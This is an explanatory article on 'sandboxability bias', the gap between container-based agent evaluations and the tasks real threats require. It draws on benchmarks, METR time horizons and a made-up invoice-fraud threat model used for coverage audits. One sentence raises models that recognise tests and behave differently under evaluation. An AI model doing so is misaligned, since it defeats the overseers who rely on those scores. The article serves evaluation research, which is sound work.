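# Sandboxability bias in agentic evaluations

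## How agent evaluations work and why their tasks must fit in a container

Sandboxability bias is the error that arises when a test suite for AI agents includes only tasks that can run in a container. A container, or sandbox, is an isolated software environment that evaluators can reset to the same state for every run. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies, government institutes and independent groups test agents partly to find out whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Most of these tests run in containers, but much of what a real attacker or fraudster has to do would not fit in one.

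An agentic evaluation is a test in which a model takes many actions with tools to finish a task, and evaluators score the outcome. Older AI tests mostly asked multiple-choice questions or compared a model's text with a reference answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic evaluations as tests where the agent may reason, write code and run commands for many steps, but only the final state counts.

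### What a task consists of

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 87 tasks to measure whether "skills", written packages of know-how, help agents do professional work. Its tasks are a clear example of how evaluators package a task. Each is a folder with four parts. The instruction, written by a person, gives the objective, the input format, the constraints and the expected output. The environment is a container made with Docker, a common container program, and it holds the data files and software that the task needs. The scoring script, or verifier, runs checks on whatever the agent leaves behind, with numeric tolerances where they make sense. The reference solution is a worked answer that the agent never sees. It must pass every check before the task can enter the suite, which shows that the task can be done.

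For each run, the test software builds a fresh container from a fixed recipe, gives the agent the instruction and lets it work until it submits. The script then returns a pass or a fail. Li and colleagues ran every task three times with the skills and three times without on each of 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), for a total of 9,396 runs. For the combinations they could price, the average cost per run ranged from 15 cents to $22.70.

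A pass should mean that the agent did the task, and doing the task should require the ability the evaluators want to measure. Zhu and colleagues call these conditions outcome validity and task validity, and found popular benchmarks that fail them badly. In one test of airline customer service, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, because some requests were deliberately impossible and doing nothing counted as the right response. Both conditions concern only the tasks already in the suite, so a suite could meet them and still lack the tasks most relevant to a threat.

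### Why evaluators use containers

The most obvious reason is safety, because an agent under test runs whatever commands the model produces, and nobody can predict all of them. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute names accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern, though it also runs tests in which the agent deliberately tries to break out. Its testing software, Inspect, runs outside the container and sends in the commands that the model requests. The institute grades isolation on three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the set-up protects the host machine, and how much of the outside network the agent can reach. A container may well have an internet connection, but evaluators cannot safely connect it to anything they would mind breaking or have no right to break, such as another company's network or a running power plant. A responsible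 evaluator also won't let an agent complete a harmful act, so tests of dangerous capabilities have to use a safer substitute for the last step.

Evaluators also want every run to start from the same state, so that differences in score come from the models. Zhu and colleagues advise test authors to clear out leftover data between tasks, freeze the environment on the day of release and avoid websites that keep changing. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent could read them. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), a project in which agents build the test tasks, 108 of 198 tasks had a stage that worked in the agent's own container but failed in a fresh one, most often because the build relied on something the agent had installed earlier. Live services also degrade over time. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traces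 seven recorded failures to broken tasks, including open-web tasks in which the agent encountered search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

Because each run starts from the same saved state, nothing in a task can carry over from one run to the next. Evaluators cannot reset a company whose staff remember yesterday's odd email, or a security team that changed its passwords after noticing an intruder. They either leave out tasks that depend on such people or replace the people with a script.

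Evaluators need several attempts at each task, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs for each model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Containers make this practical, since evaluators can run many copies side by side. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by contrast, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. One run cost about $1,000, of which $25 paid for developing the app and nearly all the rest for checking whether Apple had finished its review. At that price, the 9,396 runs of SkillsBench would have cost more than $9 million. The need for repetition therefore makes it harder to use tasks that consume materials, tie up a licence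 or a machine, or wait on other people's schedules. It also makes it harder to use very long tasks, even those that would fit in a container. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one experiment, in which Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, at about $20,000.

With thousands of runs, people cannot read them all, so a script has to do the scoring. Li and colleagues accept only tasks with fixed, programmed checks, and do not let another language model act as judge. A script can confirm that a program runs or that a number lies within tolerance. It cannot confirm that a receptionist believed a phone call or that a research plan was worth pursuing, except through some stand-in for those outcomes. (METR has begun to add tasks that its own staff score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).)

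Little of this filtering is recorded. Li and colleagues report that they cut 400 submissions down to 87 tasks, but all 400 already came with an environment, a reference solution and a scoring script. A good task that nobody could put in a container is not counted even among the rejected submissions.

*SkillsInjector* (2026), a later paper that reuses SkillsBench, gives a rare account of how tasks get excluded. The researchers could not reproduce 18 of the 87 tasks offline in their own containers. Some would not build, and others needed public web services, paid services, online model registries or remote graphics processors while the agent worked. The researchers had fixed the exclusion rule in advance, and they compared all their methods on the same 69 remaining tasks. This is a sound way to rank methods, but much less sound for measuring how much an agent can do in absolute terms, which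 a threat assessment needs to know.

### Excluded tasks and simplified tasks

Sandboxability bias excludes some tasks that matter to the threat and simplifies others to fit the container. The simplified tasks are harder to notice because they keep their names. SkillsBench, for example, has 14 tasks on industrial and physical systems, including hvac-control, adaptive-cruise-control and grid-dispatch-operator. Each runs in a Docker container and ends with a scoring script, so none of them involves a real air conditioner, car or power grid. This hardly matters for measuring the value of skills, but it would be a mistake to treat the category as evidence about physical equipment.

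"Sandboxability bias" is a convenient label rather than an established term. It draws on the established ideas of selection bias, the error that arises when the members missing from a sample differ systematically from those present, and external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. If tasks were left out of a suite at random, its score would be noisier but still correct on average. There is good reason to think the omissions are not random. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when, as in testing, the environment can be reset and a program can compute the score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that leading evaluation platforms are also used for training. Newsroom America links the gains in coding and mathematics to solutions that a program can check, and notes that such training is harder to apply where success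 is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models therefore get most of their practice on the kinds of task that suites can include.

That argument suggests scores that are too high, but the gap can also run the other way, for instance when a container lacks some tool or help that a real attacker would have. A made-up example shows how the two parts of the bias add up. Suppose that a threat model contains 100 equally important tasks. Evaluators test 50 of them in a form close to the real one, test 20 in simplified form and exclude 30. Coverage, the share of tasks tested in a form close to the real one, is 50%. The agent passes 30 of the 50 and 14 of the 20, so the suite shows a pass rate of 63%. Now suppose that it would pass only 8 of the 20 in their real form, and 9 of the excluded 30. Its true pass rate is 47%, and the suite is 16 points too high. In general:

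error = s × (q − p) + e × (a − x)

Here s is the simplified share of the tested tasks (20 of 70), q is the agent's pass rate on the simplified versions, and p is the pass rate it would have on the real ones. The excluded share of the whole threat model is e (30 of 100), a is the pass rate the agent would have on all the tested tasks in their real form (38 of 70), and x is the pass rate it would have on the excluded tasks. Simplification contributes about 9 of the 16 points and exclusion about 7. If the agent would instead pass 27 of the 30 excluded tasks, the true rate is 65% and the suite's result is slightly too low. Evaluators who list their tasks carefully can know s, e and q, but p, a and x all depend on tasks that nobody ran.

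Three other faults of agentic evaluations are easy to confuse with this one. Contaminated test data means the model saw the test tasks, or close paraphrases of them, during training, which raises its score on tasks in the suite. Weak elicitation means the evaluators fail to draw out an ability the model has. For example, with the same skills available, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of SkillsBench in one harness and 53.1% in another. Finally, a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them than it would in use, which would distort its score even on an ideal set of tasks.

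### The time horizon

Many threat assessments cite one number from container-based tests, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR. They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. (For 21 tasks they had to rely on estimates.) A very short task asked which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster on a graphics chip. They then ran agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

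probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in the brackets is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

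Kwa and colleagues put the horizon at about 110 minutes for o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR has had trouble writing tasks fast enough to keep up. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the original suite, that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and that the doubling time on METR's original plot is four months.

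The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

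Neither re-analysis can provide evidence about tasks outside METR's suite, and the choice of tasks directly affects the level of the measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite with easier ones gives every model a higher horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task clearly matters a good deal, and METR's are mainly self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR calls them "cleaner" than real paid work, has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

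Kwa and colleagues computed the error bars on METR's time horizons by resampling the task families, tasks and runs they had, so the bars reflect the limited number of tasks in the suite but not the absence of whole kinds of task. A horizon of ten hours, for example, describes performance on checkable tasks of the kind METR can run, and does not show that a model could do ten hours of work at a laboratory bench.

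### Ruling a capability out or in

A threat assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, the steps they would take, and what each step requires. Test results provide evidence about some of these steps. Kwa and colleagues note that many AI developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide what safeguards their models need. Evaluators rule a capability out when they conclude from a test that the model lacks it, and rule it in when they conclude that the model has it.

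Evaluators usually rule out an attack by showing that the agent cannot do something the attack requires. This works only if the attacker has no way around the failed task and if failure in the container implies failure outside it. For example, an agent may be unable to break into a simulated company network by exploiting software flaws, but a real intruder might call the help desk and ask for a new password. If the suite has no help-desk task, the agent's failure is weak evidence that the intruder would be kept out. Simplified tasks can also mislead because the agent may have failed at something incidental. Kapoor and colleagues give the examples of a CAPTCHA or a limit on the number of requests, which a human accomplice could quickly deal with.

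Assessors sometimes rule out a capability even though the agent passed every step they could test, because they think the remaining steps are hard. They may be right, but their conclusion rests on the untested steps, and the test results don't support it.

Ruling in is an argument from success, and in one respect it is easier. A single genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, although, as Kapoor and colleagues caution, it may say little about how often the model would succeed. The difficulty is that most harms need every step to go right. Take a plan with five steps, of which the suite covers three, and let the agent succeed at each of the three 90% of the time, independently. It gets through all three about 73% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole plan lies anywhere between 0 and 73%, depending on two steps for which there are no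 data. (If the threat model has a person working with the agent, that person may be able to do those two steps alone. The relevant quantity is then uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than without it.)

An assessment is overconfident if its stated range is too narrow for the evidence, whether or not it puts the risk too high or too low. For the five-step plan, an assessor with no other evidence can honestly state a range of 0 to 73%, though that range isn't very helpful. A range of 60 to 70% is overconfident because it requires the agent to get through both untested steps more than 80% of the time. An estimate of "under 5%" is also overconfident because it requires the agent to fail at least one of those steps almost every time. If the untested steps turn out to be hard, the first estimate was too high, and if they turn out to be easy, the second was too low. One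 of the estimates might turn out to be right, but it would still have been overconfident because the assessor had no evidence for such a narrow range.

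## Listing what the container leaves out of a threat model

An assessor can find the gaps in a test suite only by comparing it with a list of what the attacker would have to do, and that list has to come from the threat model.

### The audit

The assessor first writes out every task in the attacker's plan, ideally before looking at the test suite, because seeing which tests exist makes it easy to forget the tasks that have none. Each task should be small enough to have a single checkable outcome. For example, "collect the money" is too broad, because opening a bank account and moving money between accounts have different requirements.

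The assessor notes next to each task any requirements that a container cannot meet. Seven are worth checking every time: special hardware, licensed software, physical access, live services, other people, money, and weeks of waiting.

The assessor then looks for each task among the tests the evaluators ran. A task counts as tested as is only if the test met every need marked beside it. If the evaluators used a stand-in for any of those needs, the task is simplified. If no test corresponds to the task, it is excluded. Simplified tasks keep their names, so someone has to open each task and see what the agent had to work with.

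Here is the result for a made-up threat model, in which a fraudster has an AI agent trick a company into paying a false invoice:

| Task | Needs beyond a container | Status | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect public facts about the company and its suppliers | None (saved web pages will do) | As it is | 1 |
| Write emails in a supplier's style | None | As it is | 1 |
| Copy the supplier's website | None | As it is | 1 |
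| Find unpaid invoices in a stolen mail archive | None | As it is | 3 |
| Get into the supplier's mailbox | Live service, other people | Simplified: a practice mail server that nobody watches | 3 |
| Read the supplier's accounts | Licensed software | Simplified: a free accounting program | 1 |
| Answer questions from the company's accounts staff | Other people, waiting | Simplified: a language model plays the clerk | 3 |
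| Get through a confirmation phone call | Live service, other people | Excluded | 5 |
| Open a bank account for the payment | Live service, other people, money | Excluded | 5 |
| Move the money before the bank recalls it | Live services, other people, money | Excluded | 5 |

The evaluators tested four of the ten tasks as they are, so coverage is 0.4. But this figure gives copying a website the same weight as getting money out of a bank. The last column therefore weights each task by how much the threat depends on the agent doing it: 1 if the fraudster could skip the task or work around it, 3 if failure would seriously weaken the plan, and 5 if failure would make the plan collapse.

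weighted coverage = (total weight of tasks tested as they are) / (total weight of all tasks) = 6 / 28 ≈ 0.21

Coverage has roughly halved, because the suite mostly tests the tasks that matter least.

Now suppose the attacker is a gang that already has people to make the phone call and handle the bank accounts. The threat no longer depends on the agent for the last three tasks, so their weights drop to zero and coverage rises to 6/13, or 0.46, even though the agent and the suite haven't changed. An assessor therefore can't determine coverage without first settling who the attacker is.

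Weights are judgements, and anyone who has already seen the scores may be tempted to give untested tasks a low weight. It helps to fix the weights before the results come in, have two people set them separately, and publish the unweighted figure next to the weighted one. Coverage is also used to calculate whether an assessment errs high or low, but because it is an average, it can hide a single untested step on which the whole plan depends. The assessor should therefore name every excluded task that has a weight of 5 beside the coverage figure.

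### Where tasks disappear

Tasks drop out when authors choose what to test, when they build the environment, when they check quality, and when somebody else later tries to run the suite. The largest losses probably come at the first stage, and they are the hardest to see because the missing tasks are never written. *OfficeTown* (2026), a suite of 406 office tasks set in 23 simulated organisations, covers eight professional fields that its designers picked for "economic relevance and digital executability", so a field that failed the second condition contributed no tasks.

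This first cut can be large. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 18,796 task requirements in 923 occupations. It kept only work that people do on computers, which left 2,131 tasks from 287 occupations, or about 11% of the tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), an audit of which jobs agents could automate or assist, also set aside O*NET's physical activities, including controlling machines, inspecting equipment and repairing machinery. Both choices make sense in studies of digital agents, but an assessor who used either list for a threat to a factory would leave out the physical tasks the threat depends on.

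*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of later losses, though its subject is narrow. Its test tasks come from recent changes to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. The team screened 786 records of possible sources, kept 203, built 156 candidate tasks from those, and admitted 53. Every task had to run on ordinary processors or a single H100, a high-end Nvidia graphics chip, so most of the screening routes dropped changes that concerned only other makers' chips before anyone tried to build a task from them.

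At the building stage, a source became a candidate only if the researchers could give it a reproducible environment, a reference solution and hidden tests. (The 156 candidates include revised versions of the same task, so subtracting 156 from 203 does not give the number of ideas lost.)

Quality checks and the final selection then removed 103 candidates. Of these, 14 needed hardware outside the standard set-up, such as several GPUs or several machines. Another 14 could not faithfully run the accepted solution or reproduce the behaviour in question, for instance because of incompatible software. The limits of the environment account for about 27% of the rejections at this stage. Williams and colleagues also dropped 28 candidates that agents solved too often and 13 that no agent had solved, so the suite's pass rate also depends on a difficulty filter. Two more candidates had passed every check,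 but nobody kept a record of why they were left out.

The remaining tasks show the effect. "Distributed execution and scheduling", the category where readers would expect work spread over many machines, has only four tasks, the fewest of the six categories. Three of the four run without a GPU.

Most suites publish much less than this. For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, experts reviewed the candidate tasks, checking among other things whether every operation was feasible in the installed software. 45% of the tasks passed, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the others failed on feasibility. In *AgenticVBench* (2026), which tests video post-production, candidate tasks that fail the checks on source files or scoring items are "not included in any denominator". This is a normal way to compute a pass rate, but the result doesn't show that any tasks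 were removed.

A finished suite can shrink again when someone else uses it. *SkillsInjector* lost 18 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks (21%) to failed builds or missing outside services. The builds failed because they relied on outside download sites or specific tool versions that were not reliably available. The paper notes that earlier users of SkillsBench had restricted themselves in the same way. A score on "SkillsBench" may therefore rest on 87 tasks or on 69, so an assessor has to audit the run as well as the published suite. In the fraud example, a 21% loss would remove about one of the four tasks tested as they are and reduce coverage to 0.3.

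*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write good training tasks for other models. The researchers drew eight tasks from each of three existing suites, after excluding those that would not build or run on their own machine. They excluded tasks because container images were published only for x86-64 (the processor type in most PCs), a package had no version for ARM processors, the task needed a graphics processor or, in one case, the suite's creators had never uploaded the test data.

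Knowing why a task was excluded helps an assessor decide what to do next. If Luo and colleagues lost a task because their machine had the wrong processor type, an attacker with an ordinary PC would have no trouble with it, and evaluators can restore it by renting a different machine. Changing machines won't restore a task that needs a real bank. The audit should therefore record the stage and reason for each exclusion, and enter "reason unknown" where nobody wrote one down.

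### Checking the list against official lists of work

The assessor's own list may also have gaps, especially where the work is dull. Attackers have to buy supplies, recruit people, drive, negotiate and do other ordinary work, so an official list of work activities such as O*NET makes a useful checklist. Two studies have already compared AI tests with O*NET.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks) onto O*NET's job families and work activities. They used a language model to classify a sample of the tasks, and human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time. Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the job families (13 of 23) and 85.4% of the activities (35 of 41). Individual benchmarks cover far less. SWE-bench, which tests fixing faults in software projects, covers 13% of the job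 families and 17% of the activities.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, mapped 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities to help banks choose models. Only 24 of the activities (59%) had any benchmark. The 17 without one include operating vehicles, staffing, and resolving conflicts and negotiating.

The gap between 35 activities and 24 probably comes partly from how the two studies count. Wang and colleagues treat an activity as covered once a single example maps to it. They also point out that many O*NET categories do not separate digital from physical work, so a desk task can cover an activity that many people do with their hands. Hudson assigned whole benchmarks according to the thinking they require. The collections also differ, since Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of physical work and two of social interaction, while Hudson used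 a catalogue of published language-model scores. The lower count seems the safer guide for a threat assessment, because an activity that one example barely touches is at best simplified.

Some of the missing work is digital. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet these fields supply only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. They attribute this to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark designers favour work with clear instructions and easily verified results. Much management work would fit in a container, but a script would struggle to score it. It is therefore worth adding an eighth column to the audit to record whether a program can check the outcome.

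Neither study measures coverage of a threat, so 56.5% and 59% should not be used in a risk estimate. O*NET describes lawful jobs and has no category for receiving stolen money. The assessor can still check whether the attacker's plan requires each of the 41 activities. In the fraud example, "resolving conflicts and negotiating" could remind an assessor to include the confirmation call.

### Common mistakes

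Counting simplified tasks as covered would raise coverage in the fraud example from 0.4 to 0.7. But a simplified task can differ greatly from a real one even when both run in a container. For 19 of their tasks, Williams and colleagues had tests that start the real server, load a real model and send it requests as a user would. Agents passed 45.9% of their attempts at these tasks, and 69.4% when the server tests were left out of the scoring. Removing any tests tends to raise the pass rate, so the researchers also removed the same number of other tests on the 12 tasks where this was possible. Removing the server tests allowed twice as many additional solutions to pass as removing the other tests did.

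Simulated workplaces need the same caution. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work that other suites leave out because no public environment exists, such as emergency triage, nuclear safety alerts and customs processing. In its 100 scenarios, a language model plays the workplace's computer system and makes up a reply to each of the agent's commands. This provides some evidence where there was none, but every task is simplified. Average success was 67.5% when the simulated system worked perfectly and 53.4% when it silently returned incomplete or outdated data, as real systems sometimes do. The choice of simulator also matters. GPT-5.2 was the best agent of the 15 models but produced the worst simulations. If an assessor has only an OccuBench result for a task at a nuclear plant, the audit entry should be "simplified".

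Another mistake is to list only the tasks that somebody tried to build. Without its three excluded tasks, the fraud example would have a coverage of 4/7, or 0.57, and the assessment would omit the phone call and the bank. An assessor who works from a suite's own exclusion record will make this mistake even if the record is very good. Williams and colleagues account for nearly all their rejected candidates, but those candidates all came from changes that programmers had already made to one piece of software.

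Assessors also sometimes read an absent score as an absent capability. Luo and colleagues guard against this by leaving unscorable runs out of their averages and counting them separately, because a zero is "a score the delivery earned" and an unscorable run is no evidence either way. They had seen the two confused in one run, where the judge model marked every item on the task's list as met but wrote the results under an unexpected label, so the software recorded a quality of zero.

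A recorded failure may also result from a flaw in the test. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes a task that required agents to report the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data, which no agent could have done. The paper audits 150 recorded failures and finds that 15.3% had been scored incorrectly, most of them because the scoring program had rejected a valid result.

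Suppose that in the fraud example the agent passes all four tasks tested unchanged and two of the three simplified ones. Scoring the excluded tasks as zero gives a pass rate of 60%, and dropping them gives 86%. Neither figure measures the whole plan, since the agent might pass anywhere from four to ten of the real tasks. The excluded tasks should stay in the table with blank scores. Hudson does this with the 17 activities that have no benchmark, because "their absence is itself a finding".

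## Tasks that need licensed software or special hardware

Software licences restrict evaluators more than attackers, who may use a pirated program or a stolen account. A company or government institute that tests a model has to follow the licence terms or leave the task out. Hardware shortages affect many attackers as well. Test authors usually substitute a free program or a smaller machine, and few have measured how much this changes the score.

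### How a licence blocks a test

Many professional programs contact a licence server when they start, and the server allows only as many simultaneous copies as the customer has paid for. A container without network access may be unable to reach the server, and an evaluator who wants to run 50 copies of a task at once needs 50 licences. One paid component can stop a test even if the rest of the code is open. *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics* (2024) gives the example of open code that needs MATLAB, a commercial program, to run.

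Other licence terms limit what customers may publish or redistribute. According to *CVC Verilog Compiler* (2016), the licences of commercial chip simulators prohibited public benchmarking. Where a licence forbids redistribution, test authors can't ship a ready-made container. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on 110 tasks in the Unreal game engine, instead supplies scripts that download each project from its public source. For 19 tasks, users must also copy a plugin from their own Unreal installation, and the researchers did not check the starting state of those tasks from end to end.

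Apple ties its operating system to its own machines, and its licence for macOS Server forbids running the software on any other computer. The older macOS 10.12 licence let a Mac's owner run two extra virtual copies on it for a few listed purposes, such as software development, but not for time-sharing services. Later terms let companies lease out Macs, but only as whole machines, to one customer at a time, for at least 24 consecutive hours, as AppleInsider's *Apple outlines device and software leasing in macOS Big Sur licensing agreement* reports. An evaluator who needs a leased Mac for ten minutes therefore has to lease it for a full day.

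Some researchers rebuild the program instead. *Screen2Bench* (2026) uses a coding agent to reconstruct applications from screen recordings, so the agents being tested never use the original. The researchers say users still need authorization and must respect licences and copyright. The paper's recordings came from HealthAdminBench, whose healthcare applications were already simulations, so the results can't show how closely a rebuilt program matches a commercial one.

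### Office programs and operating systems

*OSWorld* (2024), an influential test of agents that use a desktop computer, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a free version of Linux. Its agents use LibreOffice where many offices would have Microsoft Office, and GIMP where a designer would probably have Photoshop. The researchers also adapted 43 tasks to Windows, which each user has to activate with a licence. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, succeeded at 4.88% of the tasks it tried on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows. The researchers found a correlation of 0.7 between its results on the two systems and concluded that findings transfer to Windows with high reliability. So few successes are weak evidence for that conclusion. If the comparison used all 43 tasks, the agent succeeded about twice on Ubuntu and once on Windows.

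The newer *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) still uses LibreOffice and GIMP, and replaces 31 web services, including email and banking, with copies that the evaluators host. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the suite's 108 tasks, compared with 83.5% on a checked version of the original suite. Both suites rely heavily on free programs, so licences are unlikely to explain the gap. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours in the new suite and about two minutes in the old one. For an assessor, the absence of long professional workflows probably matters much more than the use of free programs in place of licensed ones.

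*OSWorld 2.0* reports that people rarely publish realistic workflows, partly because these depend on proprietary tools, and that public material tends towards beginners' tutorials. About 90% of its tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the software from videos, manuals and their own experiments.

The evidence on switching operating systems is better. *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) complied with Apple's licence by renting Mac minis from Amazon's cloud service. Resetting one takes 15 minutes, according to *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which cut the start-up time to 30 seconds by running macOS as a virtual machine inside a Docker container. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), an agent for operating computers, passed 69.2% of *MacAgentBench*'s 676 tasks on 30 physical Mac minis. The best agent tested in *MacAgentBench* passed 73.7%, but it was a different agent,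 so the two figures don't show whether the virtual machine affects the score.

*MacArena*, a suite of 421 Mac tasks, suggests that results from Linux carry over poorly to the Mac. According to MacPaw's project page, 221 of the tasks are adapted from OSWorld, 151 come from macOSWorld and 49 are new tasks native to the Mac. Models ranked differently on the adapted and native tasks, and one leading model trailed by over 26% on the native ones. If the native tasks were just harder for every model, scores would fall but the ranking should stay much the same. The researchers suspect that strong models have become familiar with the kinds of task in existing suites. The size of the effect is uncertain with only 49 new tasks, but the results suggest that testing on a familiar free system raises scores.

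Agents may do worse in specialist programs. In 2025 Yang and colleagues found that Anthropic's agent passed 16.1% of tasks in iMovie and Xcode, Apple's programs for video editing and software development, compared with 44.4% on the rest of the suite. OpenAI's agent passed 19.4% and 33.3% respectively. The iMovie and Xcode tasks were meant to be advanced, so some of the difference is due to harder tasks.

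### Engineering, chip design and reverse engineering

Engineers use finite element analysis to calculate how heat, stress or electric fields spread through an object, by dividing it into many small pieces. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this work with COMSOL, a commercial program. Each of the 15 main problems has a numerical answer, and checking a model's answer by running its code requires COMSOL. An engineer would select points and surfaces on the screen, but the models received a written description of them, which probably made the problems easier.

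Other engineering agents and tests use free programs. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) lists several, including ALL-FEM, which uses FEniCS, and MASSE, which uses OpenSeesPy. Their tasks differ from FEABench's, so comparing scores would not isolate the effect of the program. Mudur and colleagues expect the numerical answers to be largely the same whichever program computes them. Someone could therefore test agents on the same 15 problems in COMSOL and in a free program, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

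Models would probably score higher with the free program, because their training data contains more public code written for it. Mudur and colleagues describe COMSOL code as "low-resource", meaning there are few examples to learn from. Between 15% and 46% of the physics modules that leading 2024 models tried to use did not exist. Newer models surely make this mistake less often, though public examples are still scarce.

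*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a chip-design benchmark of 783 problems about Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The benchmark uses free tools where possible, but three categories need Xcelium, a commercial simulator from Cadence. In these categories, the model writes code that tests whether someone else's circuit works. They contain 255 problems, so a team without the licence would lose about a third of the benchmark.

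In the published results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering in a single turn, passed about 34% of the 494 problems that ask for code. It passed about 18% of the 189 that need Xcelium and 43% of the other 305. Dropping the Xcelium problems would therefore raise the model's reported score by nearly 10 points. This increase is the exclusion term e × (a − x) from the error formula, with e = 189/494, a = 43% and x = 18%. Unlike in most cases, all three values are known here.

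Those problems were hard for reasons other than the simulator. Pinckney and colleagues found that models often failed to write even valid test code, perhaps because its style differs from that of circuit descriptions. The tasks that needed a licence happened to be the ones the model did worst on. In another field, the licensed tasks might be the easy ones, and dropping them would lower the score.

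*InCoder-32B* (2026), which presents a model for industrial programming, rebuilds three of the four main stages of digital chip design with free tools in one container. It leaves out the last stage, physical implementation, which turns the design into a layout that a factory can make. The paper describes its training signals as grounded in "the same criteria that determine whether a design succeeds on real silicon", which is too strong because its tools only estimate the circuit's area and timing before any layout exists. A model trained this way also gets most of its practice with the free tools, which should raise its score on any test that uses them.

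Free tools can also hold an agent back by being slow. *CVC Verilog Compiler* reported in 2016 that its simulator usually ran 35 to 45 times faster than Icarus Verilog, the free simulator that both chip-design projects use. That figure is old and comes from a rival product, but an agent with a slow simulator can still try fewer designs under a fixed time limit.

Reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, is the task in this section most directly relevant to cyberattacks. *CrackMeBench* (2026) tests it on 20 small programs written for the benchmark or for practice, and excludes commercial software and the breaking of copy protection. An attacker looking for a flaw in a widely used product would face a much larger program, so success on the benchmark probably overstates an agent's ability. *CrackMeBench* also reports that its set-up may understate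 ability in work that depends on the graphical interface of Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering program, or on knowledge that an analyst builds up over a long project. Neither effect has been measured.

### Memory, time and missing devices

An evaluator with no graphics processors (GPUs) usually drops the tasks that need them, as Luo and colleagues did. Where a task needs an instrument, a vehicle or an embedded controller (a small computer built into a machine), test designers more often simulate the device. In Sim-Bench, another test listed in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, a model writes simulation code for vehicles, sensors and robots, and a judge model scores the code. A simulated sensor has only the faults programmed into it, so an agent never has to deal with a loose cable or a drifting reading. Simulation therefore probably raises scores, but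 none of these projects ran the same task on a real device to check.

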